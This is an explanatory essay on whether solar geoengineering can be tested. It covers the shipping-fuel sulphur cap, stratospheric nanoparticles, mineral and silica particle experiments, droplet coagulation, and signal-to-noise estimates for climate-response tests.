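A 2020 rule on ship fuel may have come closer to a sustained planetary experiment than any recent eruption. The International Maritime Organization cut the maximum sulphur content from 3.5% to 0.5%, and shipping's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 80%. Grist's *How cleaning up shipping cut pollution and warmed the planet* credits the change with potentially saving hundreds of thousands of lives a year. The old exhaust had been brightening low clouds over the ocean, so the rule ended an unintended form of marine cloud brightening. Visible ship tracks have since become rarer, but how much the planet has warmed as a result is disputed.

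*Multi-model effective radiative forcing of the 2020 sulphur cap for shipping* (2024) used four global climate models and an atmospheric chemistry model to estimate the cap's radiative forcing. Recent model-based estimates, including that one, mostly lie between 0.035 and 0.15 W/m² as a global average. Earlier simulations of broadly similar cuts gave about 0.03 to 0.33 W/m². Yuan and colleagues (2024) reported 0.2 W/m² over the ocean, or about 0.14 W/m² averaged over the whole Earth, near the top of the recent range.

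Hansen and his colleagues put the figure much higher, at up to 0.5 W/m². The climate scientist Karsten Haustein called this a more credible attempt than their previous one but thought it still involved much speculation, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at shipping aerosol emissions*.

The estimates range from 0.035 to 0.5 W/m², a factor of fourteen. At the low end, the Earth would eventually warm by a negligible amount, less than 0.03°C, while at the high end it would warm by nearly 0.4°C, as much as the proposed climate-response test would eventually cool it. Six years after the change, scientists still disagree about which end is closer to the true value.

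Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state the problem in their title, *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation is large but hard to detect*. Clouds brighten and darken with temperature, humidity and wind, and the same weather affects where the exhaust goes. A satellite can therefore record cleaner air and darker clouds together without showing that the cleaner air darkened the clouds. The rule also took effect in the year the pandemic began, and a strong El Niño followed in 2023, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate.

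In a planned test of stratospheric aerosols, researchers could install instruments beforehand and choose when to start. A layer of droplets in the stratosphere is also easier to see than a slight change in clouds that vary anyway. The shipping case is therefore weaker evidence against such a test than against the idea that the effects of every planet-wide change will become obvious within a few years.

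Some scientists also object to calling the fuel rule inadvertent geoengineering, as Yuan and colleagues did. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that many people see burning cleaner fuel as interfering less with the climate, and that the label could distort decisions about future pollution rules.

### Unexpected particles in the stratosphere

Scientists can also find errors in their models by measuring the stratosphere as it is. In April 2026, Lyu, Ahern and colleagues reported a large population of particles that most instruments had been unable to detect (*An unrecognized mode of small particles in the lower stratosphere*, *Science*).

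The key measurements came from flights by a high-altitude NASA aircraft through the far northern stratosphere in February 2023. NOAA, the US agency that led the campaign, reports in *New measurements reveal surprising abundance of stratospheric nanoparticles* (2026) that the aircraft's instruments could measure particles as small as 0.003 micrometres across. Most of the newly recognised particles are smaller than 0.11 micrometres, whereas most satellite sensors are designed for particles above 0.2 micrometres and balloon instruments typically start at 0.15–0.3.

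These particles contain little of the total material but account for up to 90% of the surface area available for chemical reactions. About half their mass is organic matter from sources at the Earth's surface. They appeared when the aircraft was sampling air with plenty of nitrous oxide, a gas that comes only from the ground, which suggests that the air had risen fairly recently.

Lyu and colleagues then compared the measurements with a global chemistry-climate model. The model produced small particles, but it wrongly formed them in the stratosphere itself. They were also often much too large and contained almost no organic matter. The model failed to reproduce the two distinct size groups in the aircraft measurements, one of small particles and the other of older, larger sulphate droplets.

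This matters for injection because acid vapour condenses on available surfaces. If sulphur dioxide enters air full of tiny particles, much of the acid it forms will coat them, and some may grow large enough to reflect sunlight. A model that omits these particles will get the number and size of the droplets wrong, along with the rate of some reactions that affect ozone. Charles Brock, who co-wrote the study, said the finding "changes everything" about how to design an injection and predict its effects.

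That may be too strong. The particles occur below 19 km, so their importance would depend on the height of the injection, and it is unclear from NOAA's account whether they would make cooling easier or harder. Pinatubo cooled the Earth whether or not they were present. But the finding is a reason to doubt precise estimates of cooling per tonne, and a good argument for more research flights, which carry none of the risks of a large release.

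### Experiments with clouds and minerals

SRM360 counted nine outdoor activities related to solar geoengineering up to 2025, few of them clearly experiments meant to advance the science or engineering. Between 2008 and 2010, a Russian team released particles in the lower atmosphere and measured the effect on sunlight, but the set-up differed greatly from stratospheric injection. A later project with the acronym SATAN released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide from a high-altitude balloon, and other researchers questioned its scientific merit. Authorities stopped better-known plans by a Harvard team and by a University of Washington team in Alameda, California.

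The longest-running work on marine cloud brightening is in Australia, where a team from Southern Cross University has been testing sea-salt sprayers over the Great Barrier Reef, hoping to shade and cool the coral during heatwaves. The researchers regard this as local adaptation, not as an attempt to change the global climate. Symes reports that ARIA is now supporting the team as it investigates how well the method works in practice, and that further outdoor experiments are planned.

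A trial like this can measure whether the sprayers make salt particles of the right size, whether the particles reach the clouds, and whether the clouds then contain more and smaller droplets. Because clouds respond within hours, small experiments can address the central physical question more directly for cloud brightening than for stratospheric geoengineering. Researchers still have to separate the spray's effect from the weather's by comparing treated clouds with many similar untreated ones. Brightening a patch of cloud over a reef also can't show how brightening a whole ocean region would affect rain on a nearby continent.

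ARIA is also funding two cloud experiments in Britain, neither of which has begun. According to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*, one would spray seawater in bursts of five to ten minutes, no earlier than 2028. The other would charge a patch of fog about the size of a tennis court during the winter of 2027–28, using about as much electricity as a person picks up walking across a nylon carpet. The only ARIA-funded outdoor experiment to have taken place so far is in northern Canada, where a team pumps seawater onto sea ice in winter to thicken it.

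The agency's one stratospheric experiment is about minerals. *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (Hunt, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025) proposed studying solids such as alumina, calcite and diamond as alternatives to sulphur, because sulphur dioxide might have undesirable side effects and research on stratospheric injection had been limited to simulations. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes the original plan, in which a modified weather balloon would carry a box of mineral dust to between 15 and 22 km, open it for up to a few weeks and bring it back.

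The team has since replaced the balloon with a solar-powered glider, which a pilot on the ground can keep in place for days or weeks. It would carry milligrams of materials such as limestone, dolomite and corundum, a crystalline form of alumina. The glider has not yet flown with the samples, and the researchers are still working on the design and looking for a site.

Laboratory analysis of the returned dust could show how ultraviolet light, cold and reactive gases change its surface. This matters because a mineral that looks harmless when fresh might behave differently after a month in the stratosphere. But dust held in a container does not drift, collide and settle as free particles would, and even a successful flight would not show how to spread the material or how long it would stay aloft.

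ARIA requires the effects of all its outdoor experiments to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. A burst of sea spray easily meets this rule. Droplets in the stratosphere can last a year or more, so even a small release there is hard to justify under the rule. This is true even though a kilogram of sulphate would have no noticeable effect on anyone. The programme is therefore easier to defend than the balloon release that Keith and colleagues proposed, but it will provide less information about free particles in the stratosphere.

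### Stardust's silica particles

Stardust Solutions, the start-up that raised $60 million in 2025, has done more laboratory work on engineered particles than most public projects. In May 2026 it disclosed the composition of its particles, which *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) describes as spheres of amorphous silica about half a micrometre across. Amorphous silica lacks the regular crystal structure of quartz, whose dust is dangerous to breathe. A second version, still in development, has a core of calcium carbonate, which should reflect more sunlight.

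SilverLining's *Engineering a Particle for the Stratosphere* describes the main chemical tests. The researchers heated the silica to smooth its surface, coated it to repel water and exposed it at about –50°C to four gases that matter for ozone chemistry. The treated silica took up roughly a tenth as much hydrogen chloride as quartz. The coating also survived hydrochloric and nitric acid vapours, and ultraviolet light equivalent to about a year in the stratosphere.

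The company also had to stop the powder sticking together. Segev and colleagues used compressed air to blow the particles apart in experiments reported in a paper listed in *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials* (Geoengineering News, 2026). With the coating, 50–85% of the powder by mass came out in pieces smaller than a micrometre, compared with 10% without it. Each tonne of powder needed about ten tonnes of air.

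Other scientists were interested but unconvinced. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, David Keith praised the work on coatings but thought the dispersal system was still "a few orders of magnitude" short of practical use. Ali Akherati, who models aerosols at the non-profit Reflective, objected that at scale the particles would collide with sulphate droplets already in the stratosphere, and sulphuric acid would condense on them. Their surfaces would then behave like sulphate and cause much the same problems.

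If Akherati is right, the particles would not keep the clean surface on which low uptake was measured in the laboratory. The fact that clean silica is nearly inert would then matter less than how quickly it gets dirty. Experiments with hydrochloric and nitric acid don't settle that, because the droplets in the stratosphere are mostly sulphuric acid and water.

Stardust planned to expose its particles to real stratospheric air. Hiar and Mathiesen (2025), in *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, reported that tests could begin in April 2026 aboard a modified aircraft flying at about 18 km. The aircraft would draw in outside air and mix it with the particles on board, releasing essentially nothing. That April, Marianna Linz, Reflective's head of research, described the tests as "supposedly beginning this month" in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on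 Its Climate Cooling Plans*.

No public evidence shows that these flights took place. *Stardust*, an entry in SRM360's tracker of outdoor experiments, lists their status as undisclosed and cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. Poulin also found it unclear whether any had happened or would happen. A 2023 investor presentation mentioned low-altitude experiments with "test particles", but Stardust told SRM360 that these were checks of measuring equipment, using commercial materials such as the white smoke from air shows.

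A contained flight would be worth doing because the air would contain the mixture of gases and background particles that laboratories struggle to reproduce. It could show how the silica surface changes over a few hours, but it could not follow the particles for a year or show what happens when the stratosphere contains millions of tonnes of them.

### How droplets grow in an existing cloud

The same difficulty affects sulphur, and it is probably the most important physical limit on what small stratospheric experiments can reveal. Droplets that collide usually merge, or coagulate. When two equal droplets merge, the result has twice the volume of either original but only 1.26 times the diameter and 1.59 times the cross-section, so the same mass of acid presents about 20% less area to the Sun. Once droplets are past the most efficient size, merging reduces the light reflected per tonne, and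 the larger droplets also fall out sooner.

The rate of merging depends strongly on crowding. If n is the number of droplets in a cubic centimetre, each has about n others to collide with, so the total number of collisions rises with n². For droplets of equal size this gives

dn/dt = −Kn²

where K measures how readily they meet. Half the droplets have merged after a time of 1/(Kn₀), where n₀ is the starting number. K is very roughly 10⁻⁹ cubic centimetres per second for droplets of about this size. A fresh plume with a million droplets per cubic centimetre would therefore lose half of them in about 17 minutes. At ten per cubic centimetre, the same loss would take about three years.

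Particles from a small release into clean air are crowded together only briefly. The wind then stretches and dilutes the plume until collisions become rare. A balloon experiment of the kind Keith and colleagues proposed could measure how particles merge in the first minutes and hours, which would help in designing nozzles and choosing how fast to release the gas.

In a maintained layer, fresh droplets keep arriving among others that have been growing for months. A small droplet and a large one collide more often than two of equal size, because the small one moves quickly and the large one is a bigger target. New acid vapour also condenses on existing droplets instead of forming new ones. Repeated injections could therefore produce larger droplets than a single eruption normally does, and a small release into clean air would not show this effect.

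The 500-tonne "scaling test" that Keith and colleagues described would put about 0.0005 grams of sulphur above each square metre of the area it covered. The climate-response test would maintain about 0.002 grams per square metre over the whole Earth if the droplets lasted a year, and deployment to counter a doubling of carbon dioxide would need at least 0.016. The cloud from Pinatubo briefly reached about 0.02, so scientists have observed a cloud of that density, but not one that aircraft continuously replenished.

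A laboratory chamber could hold enough droplets to match any of these layers, but droplets stick to the walls, and few chambers could keep them suspended for close to a year. Researchers can use chambers to measure K and then calculate the rest. This is reasonable for pure sulphuric acid, but the discovery of so many organic particles makes the calculation less certain.

Solid particles also have this problem. In another of the Stardust papers collected by Geoengineering News, Lederer and colleagues used a simplified model to compare silica and calcite released at different latitudes. Particles released in the tropics stayed up longer, but they also spent more time close together and formed larger clumps, which cancelled part of the benefit.

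Opponents of testing have a strong point, since no local experiment can reproduce a mature layer around the whole planet. But a deployment below full scale could still be informative. Satellites and aircraft could measure droplet sizes while the injection was still small, and operators could compare them with the forecast before adding more. However, the droplets would change again with each increase, so a layer maintained with one million tonnes of sulphur a year would not directly show how large they would become at eight million.

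## How large and how long a test of the climate's response must be

Even if engineers could create a stratospheric layer with exactly the intended thickness and droplet size, they would not know how temperature and rainfall would respond. To find out, they would need a climate-response test with effects that are "detectable and attributable" (Lenferna, Russotto and colleagues, 2017, *Relevant Climate Response Tests for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*). How big such a test must be is largely a matter of statistics. Two groups of scientists published fairly close estimates in 2010 and 2011, although their answers look like opposites.

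### The argument that a test would be an implementation

In 2010 Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues Martin Bunzl, Ben Kravitz and Georgiy Stenchikov argued that nobody could test stratospheric geoengineering without implementing it at full scale. One reason they gave was that droplets grow differently in an existing aerosol cloud. They also argued that internal variability would hide the effect of a small injection, as it hid the effects of the Kasatochi and Sarychev eruptions. A detectable response would therefore require a large forcing held for about a decade.

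They considered injecting about 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, the amount that weakened the African and Asian monsoons in simulations. They argued that with much less, nobody could distinguish a change in the monsoons from ordinary variation. If they are right, a test large enough to show that the injections weaken the monsoons would itself weaken them.

A smaller test area, such as the Arctic, which some researchers had suggested, would not avoid the problem. When Robock's group simulated Arctic injections, the cooling spread south to about 30°N and weakened the same monsoons. The group also pointed out that ruling out harm in a smaller region requires a longer experiment.

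Robock and his co-authors made a short, mostly qualitative argument. They compared a dose that would clearly affect the climate with eruptions whose effects were too small to notice, but did not calculate what observers could learn from a dose in between.

### A first estimate

Blackstock and colleagues had already made a rough calculation in 2009, in a study for the non-profit group Novim. They estimated the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the size of the intervention's effect relative to internal variability, as

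SNR = F√N/(Λv)

Here F is the forcing and N the number of years. Λ is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming, which they took to be about 2 W/m², so F/Λ is the change in temperature. The typical year-to-year variation, v, is about 0.1°C for the global average temperature. The square root appears because random fluctuations partly cancel over time, so a four-year average has half the noise of a single year.

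They wanted a ratio of at least 3 before calling a result conclusive. A forcing of 0.5 W/m² would change the temperature by 0.25°C and give a ratio of 2.5 after one year and 3.5 after two. They therefore thought a single year at that level might produce a detectable effect.

The calculation was deliberately optimistic. It assumes that the temperature responds at once, although the ocean delays the response by years, and that greenhouse gases are not changing the temperature at the same time. Blackstock and colleagues acknowledged that the ocean's delay and the effect of greenhouse gases would both make a real test longer or larger.

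The estimates for regional tests were still discouraging. Average summer temperature varies by about 0.3°C in the tropics and 3°C in the middle latitudes. Winds and currents also carry heat in and out, so a forcing confined to one region might change its temperature only a tenth as much as a global forcing of the same strength. With a strong regional forcing of 3 W/m², the formula gives 36 years for a conclusive result in the tropics and 3,600 years in the middle latitudes. The factor of ten is little more than a guess, but no plausible correction would make a regional trial a quick substitute for a global one.

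### The formula for a test's accuracy

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, examined the claim that "geoengineering cannot be tested without full-scale implementation". They used HadCM3L, a climate model from the UK Met Office, and held greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels. They made the Sun dim and brighten in regular cycles of 2 to 64 years instead of simulating aerosols. They ran twelve simulations of 500 years each and extracted the part of the temperature and rainfall that rose and fell in step with the sunlight.

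They could then compare this response with the model's own random variability, which was similar to that of the real climate at the scales they studied. Let r be the response of some quantity, such as global temperature, to each W/m² of forcing, and let n be the noise in one year of data. A test with a forcing of u produces a signal of r × u. After N years, the noise has shrunk to n/√N. Dividing the noise by the signal gives the relative error:

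σ = n/(r·u·√N) = 1/(s·u·√N), where s = r/n

The number s is the signal-to-noise ratio of a one-year test at 1 W/m². An error σ of 0.25 means that the measured response has a standard deviation of 25%, so it would fall within 25% of the true value about two times in three.

MacMynowski and colleagues found that s was 0.83 for global temperature, 0.66 for rainfall averaged over the world's land, 0.33 for temperature in the Indian subcontinent and 0.27 for rainfall there. Rearranging the formula gives N = 1/(s·u·σ)². For global temperature at 1 W/m², reducing the error to 25% takes 1/(0.83 × 1 × 0.25)², or about 23 years. The other entries below come from the same calculation.

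| Quantity measured | Years for a 50% error at 1 W/m² | Years for a 25% error at 1 W/m² | Years for a 25% error at 0.5 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 6 | 23 | 93 |
| Rainfall over all land | 9 | 37 | 147 |
| Temperature in India | 37 | 147 | 588 |
| Rainfall in India | 55 | 219 | 878 |

MacMynowski and colleagues estimate that a test would need about 20 years to measure the response of global temperature to within 25%, and about 50 years to measure the response of Indian rainfall to within 50%. Halving either the forcing or the acceptable error quadruples the time needed, because the time is inversely proportional to the square of each.

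The climate-response test that Keith, Duren and MacMartin later described would apply 0.5 W/m² for ten years. By this formula, it would measure the response of global temperature with an error of about 76%, and that of Indian rainfall with an error of more than twice the effect. A steady forcing would produce more cooling over a decade than the short cycles used to calculate these figures, but the cooling would be harder to separate from other changes. Either way, the test would at best confirm that the planet had cooled, and would provide almost no information about the monsoon.

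Robock and his co-authors were right that small tests cannot settle the effect on the monsoon. Even with a full-scale deployment of 4 W/m², enough to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, it would take about 14 years to measure the effect on Indian rainfall to within 25%.

### Smaller places and better statistics

Detecting a change in areas smaller than India would take even longer. MacMynowski and colleagues divided the world into boxes a few hundred kilometres across and estimated how long a test at 1 W/m² would have to run to detect a change in each box with 95% confidence. Temperature changes would take more than 50 years to detect over most of the planet, and rainfall changes would take longer.

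Later simulations with aerosols support this. *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* (2019) reports that, for rainfall minus evaporation, only 30% of the land area reached a signal-to-noise ratio of one by the end of the century. In the same scenario, the change in global average rainfall passed that threshold after about 11 years. Many places could also have become warmer by chance in the first decade, and *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment* warns that people there might conclude that the intervention had failed.

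MacMynowski and colleagues expected most local changes during a test to be too small to detect. An effect that can't be found in fifty years of local records is often too small to matter much locally in an average year. This is less reassuring about rare events, because a single failed monsoon could do great harm without providing enough data to show whether the test had made it more likely.

The formula uses one quantity at a time and no prior knowledge of physics, so better statistical methods could detect a response sooner. Fingerprinting compares observations with the pattern an intervention should produce, such as where it should cool most. Scientists already use it to identify human influence on global warming. In a doctoral thesis, Lo applied it to simulations that added 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year and could detect global average cooling within ten years, though the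 result depended on how the analysis filtered out noise.

Detecting a change is easier than measuring it, however. At a forcing of 1 W/m², MacMynowski and colleagues' formula implies that observers could detect a change in global temperature with 95% confidence after about four years, but would need two decades to measure it to within 25%. Fingerprinting also relies on a model to predict the pattern of change, so it works poorly where the model is wrong, and a test is supposed to reveal those errors.

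### Ruling out the worst case

The most encouraging result in the 2011 paper is that a test can rule out an unusually strong response long before it can measure the response accurately, because a strong response would be easier to notice than an ordinary one.

Suppose a test has measured the response per W/m². If random errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 90% chance that the true response exceeds the measured one by no more than

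1.28n/(u√N)

For a ten-year test at 0.4 W/m², with Blackstock and colleagues' figure of 0.1°C for the noise, the margin is 1.28 × 0.1/(0.4 × 3.16), or about 0.1°C per W/m². This applies to a rapidly varying forcing. In HadCM3L, the temperature responds about 3.5 times as strongly to a forcing that builds up over some 70 years, so the margin grows to 0.35°C per W/m². Multiplying by 3.7 W/m², the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives 1.3°C. MacMynowski and colleagues, with a more careful estimate of the noise, calculate 1.5°C.

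A decade-long test at about a tenth of full strength could show, with 90% confidence, that the eventual response was no more than 1.5°C above the best estimate. This upper limit matters because much of the danger in climate policy comes from the possibility that the climate is far more sensitive than expected. If the response looked alarming during the test, the operators would have good reason to stop.

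But 1.5°C is a wide margin. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change then thought that warming was very likely to be between 1 and 3°C by the time carbon dioxide had gradually doubled. If a test had given a best estimate of 2°C, its upper limit would have been 3.5°C, already outside that range. The panel has since narrowed the range to 1.2–2.4°C without any such test. A decade of weak forcing would provide only a loose independent check, though the response to dimmed sunlight might differ from the response to carbon dioxide.

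The same kind of limit is almost useless for rainfall. With the value of s for India, the margin after ten years at 0.4 W/m² is nearly four times the response the model predicts, so someone worried about a catastrophic effect on the monsoon would learn little from such a test.

### Switching the forcing on and off

It is easy to mistake a steady cooling of 0.1 or 0.2°C for the effect of a slow change in the ocean or a change in emissions. MacMynowski and colleagues therefore recommend modulation, varying the injection on a known schedule, for example two years on and two years off. Analysts would look for changes in temperature and rainfall with the same rhythm. Engineers use a similar method to detect a weak radio or light signal in much stronger noise.

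The schedule could be pseudo-random instead of regular, and a country that had decided to deploy could add the variation to a gradual increase in forcing instead of switching the whole programme off. The length of the cycle makes little difference to the signal-to-noise ratio, but MacMynowski and colleagues advise against two-year cycles because the result depends heavily on how the forcing lines up with the seasons. El Niño returns every two to seven years, so its effects could also be mistaken for the response to a short cycle.

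Blackstock and colleagues had estimated that a temperature swing of only 0.1°C, repeated every six years, could reach a ratio of 3 in 25 years. By their figures, that swing requires a forcing of about 0.2 W/m², for which the 2011 formula gives more than 300 years. The two studies broadly agree on how long it takes to measure a given temperature swing. The earlier study's estimate is shorter because it treats the temperature as responding fully within each cycle, whereas in HadCM3L the ocean prevents most of that response.

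Real aerosols would blur the signal further. Modelers can switch sunlight on and off instantly, but a layer of droplets builds up and clears slowly. With a cycle of two years on and two off, the layer would never quite reach full thickness or disappear. Longer cycles would avoid this, but a ten-year test would contain only one or two of them.

Modulating the layer would produce better data, but it would also expose people to a less steady climate than a constant layer would. Some of the warming would return during each "off" period, and each change of forcing would disturb rainfall.

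### Why short cycles exaggerate the loss of rain

A short cycle, like an eruption, weakens the monsoon because the land cools before the sea does. A sustained deployment would not disrupt rainfall in this way, according to Carnegie Science's *Geoengineering versus a volcano*.

In the HadCM3L climate model, the change in Indian rainfall per degree of global cooling was about six times as large with a two-year cycle as with a 64-year cycle, mainly because the global temperature has little time to change in two years. Rainfall responds about as strongly to a four-year cycle as to a slower one, while temperature responds 3.5 times more weakly. Applying the loss of rain per degree from a four-year test to a permanent layer would therefore overestimate that loss by a factor of about 3.5.

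Analysts could correct for this only with a model, so a test meant to end reliance on models would still need one to interpret its most important result. The correction also would not help farmers whose rains failed during the test, even if it showed that a permanent layer would have had a milder effect.

Models that simply dim the Sun also leave out the droplets' warming of the stratosphere. This warming alters the heat balance of the air below and can change rainfall before the surface cools. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) studied this fast effect using global models and much finer simulations of individual storms, and found no change in tropical circulation that was independent of surface temperature. If this is right, a test might reveal the direct effect on tropical rain fairly soon, but shifts in the rain belts would depend on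 the slower response of the surface.

### What the ocean would hide

A simple model shows how much of the response a short test would miss. Let T be the change in temperature, C the heat capacity of the part of the planet that warms and cools during the test, and λ the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree. Then

C dT/dt = F − λT

If the forcing rises and falls by u over a period P, the temperature rises and falls by

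T = u/√(λ² + (2πC/P)²)

In a very long cycle, the second term almost vanishes and the temperature changes by the full u/λ. In a four-year cycle involving the top 70 metres of the ocean, 2πC/P is about 10 W/m² per degree, compared with about 1.3 for λ, so the temperature changes by only 0.1°C for each W/m² of u. Halving λ would double the eventual cooling but change the temperature response in this test by less than 1%. The test would mostly measure the heat capacity of the upper ocean, which oceanographers already know.

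The real climate is less extreme than this single mass of water because land and air respond faster. MacMynowski and colleagues argue that many of the most uncertain processes, including changes in clouds, water vapour and snow, act quickly enough to affect a test. They also acknowledge that the factor of 3.5 they used to convert a short-term response into a long-term one may depend on the climate's sensitivity. The true factor could be larger in a more sensitive climate, which would make the upper limit of 1.5°C too low.

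Longer cycles give better information about sensitivity. In the simple model, a 16-year cycle would raise the effect of halving λ from under 1% to about 9%, but even a 30-year test would contain fewer than two such cycles.

A short test would not reveal changes in deep currents, because they develop too slowly. MacMynowski and colleagues call this "a fundamental limitation of any short-term test". In the simulations by Pflüger and colleagues, the collapse of sinking in the North Atlantic took decades to develop, so a ten-year trial could go perfectly and still leave the risk of such a slow change as uncertain as before.

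### What smaller experiments would leave unresolved

All these calculations assume the forcing is known. Researchers would also be unsure how much forcing each tonne of sulphur produced, but much smaller releases could reduce that uncertainty. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* describes an intermediate step, in which about 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide would be released in one hemisphere over a season. One or two converted airliners could carry it, at roughly 250 tonnes a day. Satellites could follow the cloud for months, but it would be too small to affect the climate. The 2024 eruption of Ruang in Indonesia released about twelve times as much sulphur dioxide without a measurable effect on the climate.

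The cooling from each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year is currently put at about 0.07 to 0.17°C. Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty in SAI* estimates that repeated 10-tonne releases, each tracked for up to a month, might remove about a quarter of this uncertainty. The 25,000-tonne experiment, repeated over several years, might remove up to two-thirds.

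These are best cases. Reflective assumes that the larger experiment would fully establish how big the droplets become in a permanent layer. Spreading 25,000 tonnes over a hemisphere would put less than 0.0001 grams of sulphur above each square metre, over 300 times less than a deployment to counter doubled carbon dioxide. Droplets would collide much less often in such a thin cloud, so the experiment would leave more doubt about droplet size in a dense cloud than Reflective's estimate implies.

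Even in the best case, about a third of the uncertainty would remain, because that third comes from how the climate responds to a known forcing. Only a change large enough to affect the climate could test that response directly.

During a larger test, scientists would also want to confirm the forcing by measuring reflected sunlight. This is quicker than waiting for temperatures to respond, but clouds also change how much sunlight the planet reflects. In *Detection limits of albedo changes induced by climate engineering*, Seidel, Feingold and colleagues (2014) added artificial increases in reflected sunlight to twelve years of satellite data and checked how often a standard statistical test detected them. With five years of earlier records, an abrupt global increase had to reach about 0.7 W/m² to have a 95% chance of detection within a year. A test at 0.5 W/m² would be too small for that,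 and a gradual increase would be harder to detect. To be detectable, a three-month trial near the equator would have to brighten the region about three times as much as Pinatubo did.

### A test or a small deployment

The two sides agree on most of the physics. Both expect a useful test to last at least about a decade and accept that regional effects on rainfall would take far longer to establish. In 2013 Robock and MacMynowski, who by then published as MacMartin, wrote *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* with two colleagues. The four agreed that even small experiments would carry some risk, and that scientists should learn what they could from eruptions and ship tracks.

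The two papers also use "full scale" differently. Robock's group (2010) meant roughly the 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year needed to counter warming over the next few decades, which is about 1.25 W/m² at the cooling per tonne that Keith, Duren and MacMartin assumed. MacMynowski and colleagues (2011) meant the 3.7 W/m² that would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. A 20-year test at 1 W/m² is about four-fifths of full scale by the 2010 definition and a quarter by the 2011 one, so the two papers hardly disagree on this point.

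In their 2011 paper, MacMynowski and colleagues write that activities of this size "could accurately be described as sub-scale deployment", though they call them tests. Their decade-long test at 0.4 W/m² would need about 1.6 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, a third of the amount Robock's group discussed. Using less would meaningfully reduce the risk, but the test would still deliberately change everyone's climate.

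Some supporters of research have since dropped the word "test" for anything so large. Reflective's *Scientific Advisory Board: 2024 Meeting Report* (2025) uses "experiment" only for releases with no detectable effect on the surface climate, and calls everything from the first deliberate cooling up to 0.5°C "early deployment". Since the world is warming by about 0.23°C a decade, Reflective expects this stage to last one or two decades, during which governments could hold the dose steady or phase it out.

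This is more candid, but it reverses the order followed in medicine, which Reflective uses as its analogy. Medical regulators see trial results before they approve general use, whereas here a government would approve the use first and learn about the climate's response as it went along. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, found that it would take 8–14 years of climate data just to tell which of several coordinated injection strategies was in use.

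Measuring the climate's response while gradually increasing the forcing works much better for temperature than for rain. Suppose the forcing grew by 0.4 W/m² a decade, roughly enough to offset continued warming, and its operators could modulate all of it, which is a generous assumption. If we add up the information from each year using the 2011 formula, the error in the estimated response of global temperature falls to 50% after about 22 years, when the forcing would be 0.9 W/m². The same accuracy for Indian rainfall would take about 47 years, when the forcing would be 1.9 W/m², half of what it takes to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide.

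## What a single planet without a control cannot show

Running a test for longer would reduce the noise from internal variability, but there would still be no untreated Earth for comparison. Researchers testing a fertiliser leave some fields untreated as a control, to show roughly what the treated fields would have produced without it. They replicate the test across many fields of each kind to measure how much yields vary by chance. They also choose which fields to treat at random, because they might otherwise pick those with better soil and attribute the higher yields to the fertiliser.

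The effect of the fertiliser on any one field is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the yield with fertiliser and Y₀ is what the same field would have yielded without it in the same year. Nobody can observe both. If there are many fields and the fertilised ones are chosen at random, the average yield of the unfertilised fields is a fair estimate of the average Y₀. A climate-response test treats the whole planet, so researchers have to estimate Y₀, which is now the climate without the treatment, some other way.

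### The untreated planet in the model

Researchers would mostly have to use a climate model to calculate how much the world would have warmed without the test. Suppose the world is 0.05°C warmer after a ten-year test than at the start. If it would otherwise have warmed by 0.23°C, as at the current rate, the test cooled it by 0.18°C. If it would have warmed by 0.33°C, the test cooled it by 0.28°C, over 50% more. The measured temperature would be the same in both cases. Errors of this size are quite possible, since the highest estimate of the forcing from the 2020 ship-fuel rule is 0.5 W/m², as large as the forcing in the proposed test.

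A test meant to check the models would therefore depend on a model for its control. This is only partly circular, because a model can be right about greenhouse warming and wrong about aerosols, and scientists can check its greenhouse warming against decades of records from before the test. The problem is worse for regional rainfall, which models simulate poorly with or without aerosols. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, warns that relying too heavily on models can create false confidence.

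One response is to improve the models with small experiments. O’Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, accept that such experiments cannot resolve most uncertainties about the large-scale climate, including the effect on monsoons, but defend them as a way to correct particular parts of a model. Small experiments can also include the comparisons that a planetary test lacks. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an aircraft releases a tonne of sulphur dioxide over the pole using three different technical set-ups, so researchers can compare the plumes.

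The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann objected in a 2025 letter to the Guardian that nobody had shown how small trials would answer the important questions about sustained global use. O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that such critics overlook the central role of models. Both sides are partly right, because better measurements of droplets would make simulations with aerosols more accurate but would do little for simulations without them, where the main errors come from clouds and the ocean.

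### Bunzl's comparison with vaccines

Martin Bunzl, the philosopher in Robock's group, contrasts geoengineering with a vaccine, which doctors can try on one person "without putting everyone else at risk". He argues that nobody can build a scale model of the atmosphere or "tent off part of the atmosphere", so the only next step after a computer model is a test on the whole planet. *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, an extract in The Nation from a book by Naomi Klein, quotes him and concludes that a meaningful test would make billions of people guinea pigs for years.

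Bunzl is right that a climate-response test would expose everyone, but he overstates the case when he says the next step must be full-scale implementation. Operators could start with a small dose across the whole planet. Vaccine developers also start with small doses, but they can increase the dose in a few dozen volunteers before exposing anyone else. Each increase in a planetary test would reach the entire population, with or without its consent.

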